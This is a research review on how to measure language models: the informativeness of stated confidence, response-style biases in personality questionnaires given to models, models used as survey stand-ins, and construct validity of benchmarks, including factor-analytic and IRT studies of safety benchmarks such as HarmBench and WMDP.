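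With a cut point of 50, almost every answer counts as confident, including the errors, and 24 of the 33 models are classified as Invalid. With a cut point between 90 and 95, 28 or 29 of them are classified as Valid. At 100, most verdicts change back to Invalid because many correct answers count as low confidence.

All these verdicts can be right, since they concern different questions. A company that sends a question to a human whenever the model's confidence is below 50 would almost never send one, so the confidence is useless to that company. The same numbers might work well with a cut-off of 95. But a tester who tries six cut-offs and reports the best one gives an uninformative model six chances to pass. Gemma 3 12B is Valid at 95, yet its AUROC is 0.505, almost exactly chance level.

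Small models use even less of the scale. Cacioli (2026) registered predictions and rules in advance, then asked seven small models 524 trivia questions in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*. On average, 91.7% of the stated confidences were 95 or higher. An older version of the screen, with a cut point of 50, classed all seven models as Invalid. Their AUROC values were still between 0.527 and 0.683, because the models gave their few lower ratings slightly more often to wrong answers than to correct ones.

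Cacioli also had the models state their confidence by choosing one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Accuracy fell below 5% in five of the seven models, most of which had scored between 59% and 76% when they stated confidence as a number. The new instruction described how to classify confidence but did not ask for an answer, so the models may have named a category without answering the question. If so, the low accuracy reflects the wording of the prompt rather than what the models knew.

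The wording of the prompt matters for larger models too. Cacioli reanalysed another team's data on 11 models, ten benchmarks and 17 ways of asking for confidence. With a cut point of 90, 19% to 60% of results were Invalid, depending on how the researchers asked.

A model's confidence may be informative in one format but not in another. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 80B Thinking did badly when they had to keep or withdraw answers, but when they rated their confidence from 0 to 100 on MMLU questions, their AUROC values were between 0.745 and 0.769. Three Gemma models did well at keeping or withdrawing answers but badly at rating their confidence. Across all 20 models, the correlation between the two results was practically zero (−0.07).

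Chance in the MMLU results can't explain this, because the models' AUROC values on two different samples of MMLU questions correlated at 0.88. But the battery and MMLU differ in both the kinds of questions they contain and the way models state their confidence, so we don't know which made the difference. A tester could find out by using both confidence formats with the same models on the same questions.

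### Does the screen add anything?

The screen is largely a significance test with clinical names. RBS is the standard statistic Youden's J with its sign reversed, and the five models that did not get a Valid verdict are exactly the five whose r is not significantly above zero. Cacioli accepts both points but argues that the screen is valuable because it explains why a model failed.

That explanation helps a tester decide what to do next. If a model withdraws every answer, a different way of asking may help. If it keeps 23 of 24 wrong answers, the tester needs more questions before concluding anything. A correlation near zero would not distinguish these cases. But L and Fp already contain this information, so a tester who reports the four counts and the two rates would lose little by omitting the verdict.

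The evidence that verdicts predict anything else is weak. In April 2026, Cacioli reported that Valid models were better than Invalid ones at giving their correct answers higher confidence than their wrong ones, with a gap of 2.81 standard deviations in AUROC. But the AUROC came from the same questions and mostly the same decisions as the verdict. When confidence has only two levels, AUROC equals (1 − RBS)/2, so each can be calculated from the other. Cacioli had added a second decision, the bet, which made the two measures slightly different but not independent. The recording errors that affected the April papers also inflated the gap, and Cacioli has withdrawn the claim.

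A better test would screen models on one set of questions and then check whether their confidence helps users on another set. The comparison between the battery and MMLU comes closest to this, and the result on the battery did not predict the result on MMLU.

Cacioli also settled several of the rules after seeing the data they were applied to. The thresholds come from the first version, but the treatment of non-answers, the condition for Valid, the choice of question groups and the cut points came later. The new condition for Valid moved two models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 nano, from Valid to Indeterminate. The change was sensible because it stops the screen from passing random answers, but nobody has yet tried the final rules on new models that keep or withdraw answers. The study of small models did fix its rules in advance, but it used the older version, and its result was almost certain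 once the models had rated their confidence at 95 or more on nearly every question.

These weaknesses affect the verdicts more than the underlying counts. Even if 0.95 is the wrong threshold, we still learn something from Gemini 3.1 Pro keeping 23 of its 24 errors.

### Is stated confidence only a trained habit?

Another objection is that "90% sure" is a phrase a model has learned to produce, not a report on its state of mind. Training can change how a model states confidence. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), further training left Google's Gemma 3 4B using only two values, 5% and 95%.

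Cacioli replies that the screen needs only a link between confidence and correctness, whatever produces it. This is right for the purposes of the screen. A weather forecast can be informative even if the computer that made it doesn't understand rain, and a model that states only 5% or 95% confidence can be useful if it gives 95% to correct answers and 5% to incorrect ones.

There is also evidence that stated confidence depends on something inside the model. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 27B, a larger model whose internal activity they could read and change. They investigated whether the model computes its confidence only when asked for it or has already done so by the end of its answer.

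Researchers took the model's internal activity at the line break just after an answer and swapped it between questions. When they replaced activity from a confident answer with activity from an unsure one, the model's stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Swaps between two confident answers had much less effect. In another experiment, they prevented the model from drawing directly on the question and answer at the point where it writes its confidence. This made little difference, which suggests that the model had already formed its confidence and was retrieving it.

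The probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer explained only 10% of the variation in its stated confidence, while its internal activity after the answer explained 38%. Its stated confidence therefore reflects more than those probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether this counts as introspection in a stronger sense. The model's confidence was also far from accurate, with an AUROC of 0.71.

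### How informative is stated confidence in other studies?

Other researchers also find that stated confidence often carries information, in amounts that vary with the model and the task. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better, and the models' scores ranged from 0.103 to 0.367. Random guessing among four options with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875, and five models did worse.

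A model can score better than it would by always stating the same confidence, and still be unable to recognise its own errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, so if it had stated 82.7% confidence after every answer, it would have scored 0.827 × 0.173 = 0.143. It actually scored 0.103, where lower is better, so its confidence did vary with correctness. But the test mixes calculations with questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. A model could do well by telling these two kinds of question apart, even if it could not tell its correct calculations from its incorrect ones.

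ffrench-Constant and colleagues also treat refusals differently from Cacioli. They record each one as a random answer with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would flatter a model that refuses the hardest questions. This is a fair concern, but it puts back the kind of value that caused trouble in Cacioli's data, a confidence that the model never stated. Most refusals on the questions about exact words in books concerned copyright, so 25% says little about how sure those models were. Neither method is neutral, and the number of refusals matters under both.

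When a tester asks for a model's confidence can matter as much as which model is tested. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated its confidence on mathematics problems before and after solving them. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.500 before, no better than chance, and 0.791 after. Gains on factual recall were modest, perhaps because recalling a fact gives a model less information about its answer than working through a problem does. Confidence can also be harder to measure when a model reasons at length. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) reports that direct estimates of confidence did poorly on long reasoning, and that the methods best at separating right answers from wrong ones were not the best calibrated.

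In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) reviewed a range of ways to measure confidence on factual questions and found AUROC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. The average in Cacioli's atlas, 0.697, is at the bottom of that range. Yona and colleagues also simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding the least confident answers, a user would have to discard 52% of the correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, the user would still lose about 28% of them. The loss would fall below 5% only with an AUROC of at least 0.95, which no method they reviewed had reached on such questions.

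## Do response styles distort questionnaires given to models?

Response styles distort models' questionnaire scores much more than people's. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models a 300-statement personality test. They attributed 81% to 90% of the variation between models to a bias towards one end of the answer scale, compared with 9% to 16% of the variation between people. Testers can subtract much of this bias, but the self-description that remains may still reveal little about how a model behaves.

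### Four response styles

Without an answer key, testers have to look for response styles in the pattern of the answers.

| Response style | Example | Pattern in the item-level data |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement bias | The model agrees with both "I stay calm when plans change" and "I worry a lot" | Ordinary statements suggest a calm model, reversed ones an anxious model |
| Socially desirable answering | The model describes itself as calm, kind, organised and curious | Flattering answers on every trait, without contradictions |
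| Preference for a position or label | The model picks option A, or the last option, whatever it says | When the tester reorders the options, the letter or position stays the same and the answer changes |
| Identical answering | The model answers 4 to every statement | No variation at all |

Socially desirable answering is the hardest response style to detect, because a model that really is calm and kind would give the same answers. Testers can detect it only by changing the situation, for example by checking whether the answers become more flattering once the model can tell that it is taking a personality test.

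A model that gives every item the same answer may have an extreme bias toward agreeing or toward one label. If it always answers 5 for "strongly agree", the tester can reverse the scale so that 5 means "strongly disagree". If the model still answers 5, it is biased toward the number. If it switches to 1, it is biased toward agreeing.

### Early evidence from 2023 and 2024

*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) compared three models with about a million people on a 50-statement personality test. It measured agreement bias as the average score on ordinary statements minus the average on reversed statements, after reverse-scoring the latter. This difference is about 0 for a consistent respondent and 4 for one that always answers 5. People averaged close to 0, GPT-4 scored 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5. GPT-4's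 bias was within the human range but exceeded that of 89% of people.

They also had the models take another test as 100 different characters. When people take this test, the statements fall into five groups whose answers vary together, one for each of the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). None of the models' answers showed this pattern, so a high extraversion score may not mean the same thing for a model as for a person.

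Option order caused similar problems in opinion and population surveys. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey, with the options in many orders. If a question has k options, a model with no preference for a label should choose "A" with probability 1/k on average over all the orders. They subtracted 1/k from each model's actual probability of choosing "A" and found a substantial bias in every model.

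Averaging over the option orders removed this bias, but the adjusted answers of models without chat training were close to an even split between the options, whatever the question. The answers of chat-trained models varied more. A model that answers almost at random will look most similar to whichever group's answers are most evenly spread, which gives a simple explanation for some earlier claims that models represent the opinions of particular groups.

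In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) varied how many statements from a 100-statement personality test they gave a model at once. GPT-4's average neuroticism score fell from 2.87 out of 5 with one statement at a time to 2.02 with 20 at a time. Its scores on the other four traits, which people generally admire, rose by 0.7 to 1.0 points. The average shift was 1.2 human standard deviations, enough to move an average person above about 88% of the population.

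GPT-4 seemed to react to being tested. After seeing five statements, it could identify them as part of a personality test more than 90% of the time. When it saw only one statement at a time, telling it that it was taking a personality test changed its answers about as much as showing it five statements at once. Rewording the statements or shuffling their order made little difference. Reversing all of them reduced the shift in its answers from 0.81 to 0.38 points.

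### Separating bias from trait in newer models

Meyer and colleagues assume that each answer combines a trait level θ and a bias b. On a five-point scale, a model's average answer is F = θ + b on ordinary statements and R = (6 − θ) + b on reversed ones, before any reverse-scoring. Solving for the two unknowns gives:

b = (F + R)/2 − 3

θ = 3 + (F − R)/2

Suppose a model averages 4.5 on ordinary statements about calmness and 3.5 on reversed ones. Its bias b is 1 and its trait level is 3.5. A test with only ordinary statements would give it 4.5 for calmness, while a test with only reversed statements would give it 6 − 3.5 = 2.5. The model would look calm or anxious depending on which statements the test used. Sühr and colleagues measured agreement bias as the gap between these two scores, which equals 2b.

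With many respondents, the correlation ρ between F and R shows whether trait or bias varies more. If people differ mainly in their traits, those who agree with the ordinary statements disagree with the reversed ones, and ρ is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, ρ is positive. The share of the variation due to bias is:

(1 + ρ)/2

For neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 among nearly 21,000 people and +0.68 among the 56 models, which gives bias shares of 9% for the people and 84% for the models. Among the models, ρ stayed positive for every trait even when Meyer and colleagues left out the five that gave the same answer to all 300 statements.

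More capable models had less bias, although size alone made little difference among open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Ten proprietary models, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, had about as much bias as the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and roughly twice as much on openness and extraversion. Some models leaned towards agreeing and others towards disagreeing, so training models to please their users can't easily explain the pattern.

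These percentages describe differences between models. If all the models had similar traits, even modest biases would make the percentages high, and developers do train their models towards a similar helpful character. The finding is therefore better evidence against ranking models by personality than against any single model's description of itself. It also provides little evidence about socially desirable answering, because the main test presented each statement in a separate conversation, and Salecha and colleagues found the least socially desirable answering in that condition.

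Replacing statements with choices doesn't avoid the problem. In a typical risk test, a model chooses between a safe lottery and a risky one, labelled A and B. A model that tends to pick the letter B looks risk-seeking if the risky option is always B. Meyer and colleagues found larger biases on their risk tests, which included both choices and statements, than on the personality test.

### How researchers screen human answers

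A related problem in human surveys is that some people don't read the questions. *More than just noise* (Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan, 2026) puts the usual share of careless respondents at 8% to 12%. To detect them, researchers look for long runs of one answer and for contradictory answers to statements with similar or opposite meanings. They also add items that tell people which option to choose, or statements that nobody should endorse. *Inattentive responding can induce spurious associations between task behaviour and symptom measures* (Zorowitz, Solis and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "I competed in the 1917 Summer Olympic Games", which is false for everyone because no Games were held that year.

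Careless answers can make real relationships look weaker. Ertuna and colleagues gave 1,112 students a questionnaire on sustainable development in which one item told them to choose "Neutral". After they removed the 126 students (11%) who chose something else, scores correlated slightly more strongly with related questionnaires.

Careless answers can also create relationships that don't exist. *Careless Responding Threatens Factorial Analytic Results and Construct Validity of Personality Measure* explains that random answers weaken the correlations between statements, while giving the same answer to every statement strengthens them. Random answers can also create false correlations when a symptom is rare. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people answer at random on a five-point scale, and that 10% of the other 900 have the symptom. Four of the five options count as reporting at least some of the symptom,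 so about 80 of the careless people will report it, along with 90 of the attentive ones. Nearly half of the people who seem to have the symptom are careless respondents. If they are also careless on a test of learning, the symptom will seem to be associated with poor learning.

Zorowitz and colleagues found such false correlations in online studies. In one, 22% of 386 participants gave an impossible or very unlikely answer to at least one check item. Removing these people reduced the share who reached the clinical threshold for hypomania from 13% to 4%, and the false correlations disappeared. A larger sample would have made the false correlations more likely to reach statistical significance, because the carelessness affected both measures.

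Agreement bias can also create a false link between questionnaire scores and stated confidence. *Biased and inattentive responding contribute to apparent metacognitive biases in mental health* (Sarna, Dar and Mazor, 2026) reanalysed three studies in which people completed psychiatric questionnaires and rated their confidence in simple judgements. In one study, confidence had an average correlation of 0.13 with scores on ordinary statements and −0.04 with scores on reversed statements. A real link between symptoms and confidence should give similar correlations for both. A study that compares models' personality scores with their stated confidence could easily find the same kind of false link, since a model that favours high numbers may do so on both scales.

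### Which of these checks make sense for a model?

Contradictory pairs are probably the most useful check for models, because they directly test whether answers depend on content. *MindShift* (2025) used the pairs in the MMPI to screen several models. Models that scored above the usual human cut-off for inconsistent answers produced untrustworthy results, while the others had good reliability.

Checking for identical answers also makes sense, and it would have flagged five of the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested. However, if the tester puts each statement in a new conversation, the answers have no order, so the length of a run of identical answers is meaningless. In that case, the tester should count how often each answer occurs.

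An item such as "choose Neutral" mostly tests whether a model follows instructions, which developers train chat models to do. A model could therefore pass and still agree with every ordinary statement. Researchers use response times to catch people who rush, but a model's response time depends on its hardware and the length of its reply.

Statements that nobody should endorse are harder to interpret. A model that agrees that it competed in the 1917 Olympics may be ignoring the content or playing a human character. Personality tests also contain many statements that are odd for a model, such as "I like to go to parties". A tester would need to write statements that are false for both people and models, and decide in advance how to treat a reply such as "I am an AI".

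### A questionnaire written for models

Many researchers blame the poor results on the tests, which psychologists wrote for people, who have bodies and social lives. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this explanation by writing 300 items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests, adding disclaimers and agreeing too readily with users. The items included 240 statements to rate from 1 to 5, about half of them reverse-scored, and 60 short scenarios with four options. All 25 models answered every item 30 times, in a new conversation each time.

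Contreras then looked for groups of statements on which models' answers varied together. This method, called factor analysis, produced five groups, or factors, which together kept 100 of the 240 statements:

- Responsiveness: adapting to the user and engaging with the request
- Deference: staying within the request and withholding judgement
- Guardedness: caution and refusal of ambiguous requests
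- Boldness: original and opinionated answers
- Verbosity: disclaimers, preambles and unrequested offers of help

Contreras found almost the same five factors in the first 15 runs and the last 15, and usually also after removing all of one developer's models. Agreement bias was small, with a gap of at most 0.22 points between ordinary and reversed statements within a factor. But Boldness and Verbosity kept few reversed statements, so agreement bias is harder to rule out for those two factors.

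To see whether the self-descriptions were accurate, Contreras gave each model 20 ordinary user requests, five times each. This produced 2,500 replies, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 of them for the same five traits. Three language models served as judges of all the replies except those from their own developers' models. The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | 95% interval | Judge and human ratings |
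|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | −0.21 to 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | −0.54 to 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.49 to 0.16 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.33 to 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | −0.18 to 0.70 | 0.53 |

Models' self-reports agreed little with human ratings on four of the five traits. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's self-reported guardedness was far below the average for all models, but people rated it slightly above average. Llama 4 Maverick's self-reported guardedness was slightly below average, while people rated it far above average.

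Noise in the human ratings can't fully explain these results. Ratings of Guardedness were reliable enough to allow a correlation of up to 0.78, but the observed correlation was slightly negative. Ratings of Verbosity allowed a correlation of at most about 0.55, so the observed 0.40 is fairly high, although its interval includes zero.

Contreras also compared self-reports with features that software can count. Models that described themselves as verbose wrote barely more words (a correlation of 0.12) but made somewhat more unrequested offers of help (0.35). Self-reported Responsiveness was unrelated to the use of headings, lists and other formatting (0.09). Contreras did not interpret a count of refusal phrases because it disagreed with human ratings of Guardedness, and the study had no counts designed for Deference or Boldness. The evidence against self-reports of these three traits therefore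 comes from the human raters.

In this study, models' self-reports didn't match their behaviour even when the traits were taken from models' own behaviour. This greatly weakens the explanation that the mismatch arises because human traits don't fit models. Another possible explanation is that models answer questionnaires differently from ordinary requests. The scenario results support this, since the models' rankings on scenarios were unrelated to their rankings on statements about the same behaviour (average correlation −0.07).

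The results for single traits are uncertain because the sample has only 25 models, many from the same developers. Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. The average correlation across the five traits is more precise, at 0.09 with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18, so self-reports were at best weakly accurate overall on these 20 requests.

Self-reports of Responsiveness had a correlation of 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. This difference was only just statistically significant, and Contreras did not correct for multiple comparisons. If it is real, a tester who used only AI judges would wrongly conclude that the self-reports were accurate.

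### Models as stand-ins for survey respondents

Researchers also ask models to answer questionnaires as other people would, usually to save the cost of a survey. These studies aim to reproduce human answers, so a model could do well in them and still describe itself inaccurately, or the reverse.

In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) used a 68-item survey of 263 Lithuanian employees about organisational change, work engagement and job performance. They gave 37 models the profiles of 100 of these employees, including details such as age, education and job role, and asked the models to answer the survey as each person. They then scored the models' answers from 0 to 1 for similarity to the full human data, including how often people chose each answer and how the answers correlated.

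The best model scored 0.81, and the real answers of the same 100 employees scored 0.89. A simple statistical program, which copied the answer frequencies and correlations of the other 163 employees, scored 0.82. This comparison favours the program because, unlike the models, it used real answers to the same questions. The result suggests that a researcher who has 163 real respondents would gain little from a model, but it doesn't show whether a model is useful to someone who has none.

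The models agreed with statements only slightly more than people did. The larger difference was that the models chose the midpoint more often and the ends of the scale less often, although they had been told to use the full range. The answers of a typical simulated person had a standard deviation of 0.79 points, compared with 1.19 for a real one.

The models usually got the direction of relationships right. For example, all 37 gave managers higher overall scores than other employees, as in the human data. They were worse at matching the strength of those relationships. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used each model's answers to build a formula that predicts job performance from attitudes and engagement, then tested it on real employees. On average, the formulas did worse than predicting the same performance for everyone, though four models' formulas did as well as one built from human answers.

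The simulated answers also contained relationships that were absent from the human data. The researchers had found no significant effect among people in seven chains where one attitude might affect an outcome through another. Four of these chains showed a significant effect in the models' pooled answers. Pooling makes significance easier to reach, but even single models, with at most 100 simulated people each, showed a median of two such effects. A researcher looking for new causes of good performance could easily mistake one of these effects for a discovery.

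In all 31 models that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė checked, simulated people who agreed more with ordinary statements agreed less with reversed ones on two of the questionnaires. Meyer and colleagues found the opposite, but they compared different models, each answering without a profile. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared simulated people with different profiles within the same model, so the traits vary a lot while the model's own bias stays roughly the same.

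### Can self-reports still be informative?

*The Personality Trap* (2026) reviews several studies and finds support for treating personality tests of models as valid and reliable, though it also lists researchers who disagree.

The best evidence for this view comes from experiments that change a model's personality through its instructions. *MindShift* added prompts meant to raise or lower particular MMPI scores. With large chat-trained models, the scores moved in the intended direction in 95% to 100% of cases. Serapio-García and colleagues (2025), whose work Contreras reviews, tested 18 models and found that such prompts also changed the text the models wrote in other tasks. For the largest chat-trained models, the trait scores also correlated at about 0.80 to 0.90 with established human benchmarks.

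These results are hard to explain if models ignore the content of the statements. They show that a questionnaire can detect a character the model has been told to play, which helps in checking whether a prompt has worked, but not that a model without such a prompt describes itself accurately. An actor told to play an anxious person can fill in an anxiety questionnaire as that person would, and the result reveals little about the actor.

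Contreras tested models without assigned characters, which is closer to how a buyer or safety tester would use a self-report, and found a possible match between self-reports and behaviour only for Verbosity. Stated confidence has been more reliable, since most of the 20 models Cacioli screened were more confident when they were right. Self-reports may therefore be informative about some things and not others, so a tester has to check each kind against behaviour before relying on it.

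### What reversed statements, shuffled options and repeated runs can repair

Reversed statements let a tester estimate agreement bias and subtract it. They work less well if a model misreads negations such as "I do not worry", but Meyer and colleagues got almost the same results when they left out the reversed statements that contained negations. Reversed statements can't remove socially desirable answering, which is consistent across ordinary and reversed statements.

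Changing the order of the options can cancel a preference for a position. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the order moved a small model's average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the researchers used each order for half of the answers. With the two orders combined, a model that always picks the last option would look moderate, so the tester should also check each order separately. Using the reversed order for every item would only replace one bias with another. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the scale on half of the statements in a questionnaire, but they have not tested this.

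Repeated runs reduce random variation, but not a response style that stays the same in every run. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė repeated part of their survey 20 times, and 23 of 31 models were at least as consistent as people who retake such a questionnaire. Their answers still differed from human ones in the ways described above.

A tester can check for socially desirable answering by presenting the statements one at a time and then 20 at a time, as Salecha and colleagues did. The difference between the two sets of answers shows how much the presentation affects them, but it doesn't show which set describes the model better.

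## Does a consistent score show that a test measures what its name says?

A consistent score shows that a test measures something, but not necessarily the ability in its name. Even a test with clear questions, correct answer keys and flawless grading can have this problem, because every question may also require a second ability.

### A maths test that is half a reading test

Suppose each question on a mathematics test comes at the end of a three-page story. A model has to find the relevant numbers in the story before it can calculate anything, so its score depends on both maths and reading.

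To see what this does to reliability, treat a model's result on one question as the sum of its maths ability, its reading ability and an independent error. Let the two abilities be unrelated and each have a variance of 1 among models, and let the error have a variance of 20. Averaging over N questions keeps both abilities in full but divides the error variance by N:

reliability = (1 + 1)/(1 + 1 + 20/N)

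The reliability is 0.91 with 100 questions and 0.99 with 1,000. But the correlation between the score and maths ability is 1/√(2 + 20/N), which is 0.67 with 100 questions and 0.70 with 1,000. It can't exceed 0.71 however long the test is, because half of the consistent differences between models are differences in reading.

GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school maths problems, is a milder real case. Its makers attribute its difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) consider it a generally valid test of such problems, but want to know how much each skill contributes before anyone treats the score as a measure of logical reasoning. Questionnaires can also give consistent results without measuring what their names say. Contreras found stable factors in models' self-reports that barely matched how the models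 behaved.

### Five kinds of evidence

Testers can collect several kinds of evidence about what a score measures. The table applies each kind to the test with long stories, assuming 1,000 questions and error-free comparison tests.

| Kind of evidence | What the tester checks | Result for the test with long stories |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the construct | Whether the questions include all the important parts of mathematics | Good, if the calculations range from algebra to probability |
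| Internal structure | Whether success on the questions varies together as expected | Good, because one pattern explains all the questions |
| Agreement with measures of the same thing (convergent validity) | The correlation with a test of bare equations | 0.70 |
| Separation from measures of different things (discriminant validity) | The correlation with a reading test | Also 0.70, which is far too high |
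| Prediction of an outside criterion | The correlation with performance at work | Strong for processing long insurance claims, weaker for pure calculation |

Only the comparison with a reading test shows the problem clearly. A correlation of 0.70 with another maths test looks reassuring by itself, even though good models tend to do well on most tests. The textbook chapter *Validity* therefore suggests checking whether GSM8K correlates more strongly with MATH, a set of competition problems, than with tests of common sense.

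### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis is a method for finding a few hidden variables, called factors, that could explain why some scores rise and fall together. It starts from a table of correlations. Suppose many models take three tests, and the correlations are 0.72 between algebra and geometry, 0.63 between algebra and physics, and 0.56 between geometry and physics.

The simplest explanation is a single factor that affects all three tests:

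score = loading × factor + error

A test's loading is the strength of its link to the factor. If the scores and the factor all have a variance of 1, and the errors are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so we can calculate the loadings from the correlations. The square of the algebra loading is 0.72 × 0.63/0.56 = 0.81, so the loading is 0.9. The loadings for geometry and physics are then 0.8 and 0.7.

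A fourth test lets us check this explanation. If chemistry correlates at 0.54 with algebra, its loading should be 0.54/0.9 = 0.6, and its correlation with physics should be 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If the correlation is actually 0.70, physics and chemistry must have something else in common, and we need a second factor.

With more tests, software searches for the loadings that best reproduce the whole table. In an exploratory analysis, the software can give any test a loading on any factor. In a confirmatory analysis, researchers set some loadings to zero in advance to test a theory. Researchers often choose the number of factors by keeping only those that explain more than factors found in random numbers.

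Researchers name the factors themselves after looking at which tests have high loadings, and they can choose the wrong name. On the test with long stories, every question requires maths and reading in the same proportion, so the software would find one factor and the researchers would probably call it maths.

Different sets of factors can also fit the same data equally well. *Validity* explains that a theory with two related abilities and a theory with one general ability plus two specific ones can imply exactly the same correlations.

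### From whole tests to single questions

A single question is usually marked right or wrong, so researchers often model the probability of a correct answer instead. In item response theory, a common formula is:

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, which sets how quickly the probability rises with ability. If a is 2 and b is 1, a model has a 12% chance of answering correctly at an ability of 0, 50% at 1, and 88% at 2.

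A multidimensional version gives each model several abilities and each question a separate discrimination for each ability:

P(correct) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)

The number d sets how easy the question is. Suppose a question with a long story has a₁ (maths) and a₂ (reading) both equal to 1 and d equal to 0. A model with a maths ability of 2 and a reading ability of −2 then has the same 50% chance of answering correctly as a model with 0 for both. On a bare equation, where a₂ is 0, the first model's chance rises to 88% and the second's stays at 50%. A test with both types of question could distinguish these models.

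Software fits such a formula by adjusting the abilities and question values to make the recorded right and wrong answers as probable as possible. Extra dimensions make the recorded answers easier to fit, even when those dimensions capture only noise. Researchers therefore hide some of the answers and check how well each version of the formula predicts them.

### What do safety benchmarks measure?

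The Allen Institute for AI's *BenchMIRT* (2026) fitted a multidimensional model to the results of 100 language models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions. Six of the benchmarks were for general reasoning and ten were for safety, but the researchers didn't give the software these labels. The two main dimensions it found matched safety and general reasoning, and the same two appeared each time the researchers repeated the analysis.

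Most benchmarks matched their labels, but some did not. BBQ, a test of social bias, aligned much more strongly with reasoning than with safety. One of its questions is about a grandson and grandfather trying to book an Uber. The question tests for age stereotypes, but a model also has to keep track of who is who, so a low score may partly reflect poor comprehension.

WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system, and in this analysis a model scored well by not providing it. Models with stronger reasoning tended to score lower. A model could therefore look safer on WMDP because it knows less. That is useful for judging risk, but it is little evidence of how the model would behave if it had the knowledge.

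HarmBench tests whether models comply with harmful requests, but its single score combines measures of different things. Its requests for phishing emails and similar help aligned with safety much more closely than its requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics.

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined HarmBench more closely, testing whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests could explain the results of 81 models on 398 items. They hid a fifth of the answers, predicted them, and repeated this five times with different answers hidden. Their main measure was log-loss, which is lower when a method gives higher probabilities to the actual answers.

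| Version | Log-loss on hidden answers | Typical probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| One ability | 0.470 | 63% |
| One ability, with a minimum pass rate for each item | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two to ten abilities, chosen by the software | About 0.28 | About 75% |
| Three abilities: direct requests, requests within a longer scenario, and copyright | 0.258 | 77% |

The statistical model with a single ability predicts the answers worst, but much of its disadvantage comes from its formula. Adding a minimum pass rate for each item closes about 70% of the gap to the model with three named abilities. The remaining gap still suggests that HarmBench measures more than one thing, which is consistent with Ai2's finding that the copyright questions are different.

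In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues used a simpler method on eight safety benchmarks. They estimated a single ability for each model on each benchmark, then applied factor analysis to those estimates. They acknowledge that questions that reward two abilities at once could distort the results, and Ai2's analysis of BBQ suggests that some safety questions are like this.

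All these estimates come from unusual data. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that researchers developed the standard tools for human tests, which typically have more test-takers and far fewer questions than AI benchmarks. BenchMIRT has about 340 questions for every model. Many models are also modified copies of one another, which *AI Cartography* warns can make results look more precise than they are.

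### One general ability, or several?

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. A standard factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variation the tasks shared.

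An earlier study named a similar factor "Artificial General Ability". Kearns argues that the factor is mostly a stand-in for model size, which explained 47% of its variation. Kearns then built a version of the analysis in which size affects every ability and an S-shaped curve, instead of a straight line, connects ability to scores. This version had three main factors, which explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variation.

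However, adding size doesn't seem to have caused this change. A version with the S-shaped curve but without size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). Controlling for size also reduced the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains part of why some models do well on everything, but probably not all of it. Changing the assumed shape of the curve was enough to turn one general ability into three, so we shouldn't treat any of these factors as a discovery about how models work.

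Kearns also tried to predict scores on tasks left out of the analysis. The new version did better than an earlier method on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the average improvement was not statistically significant.

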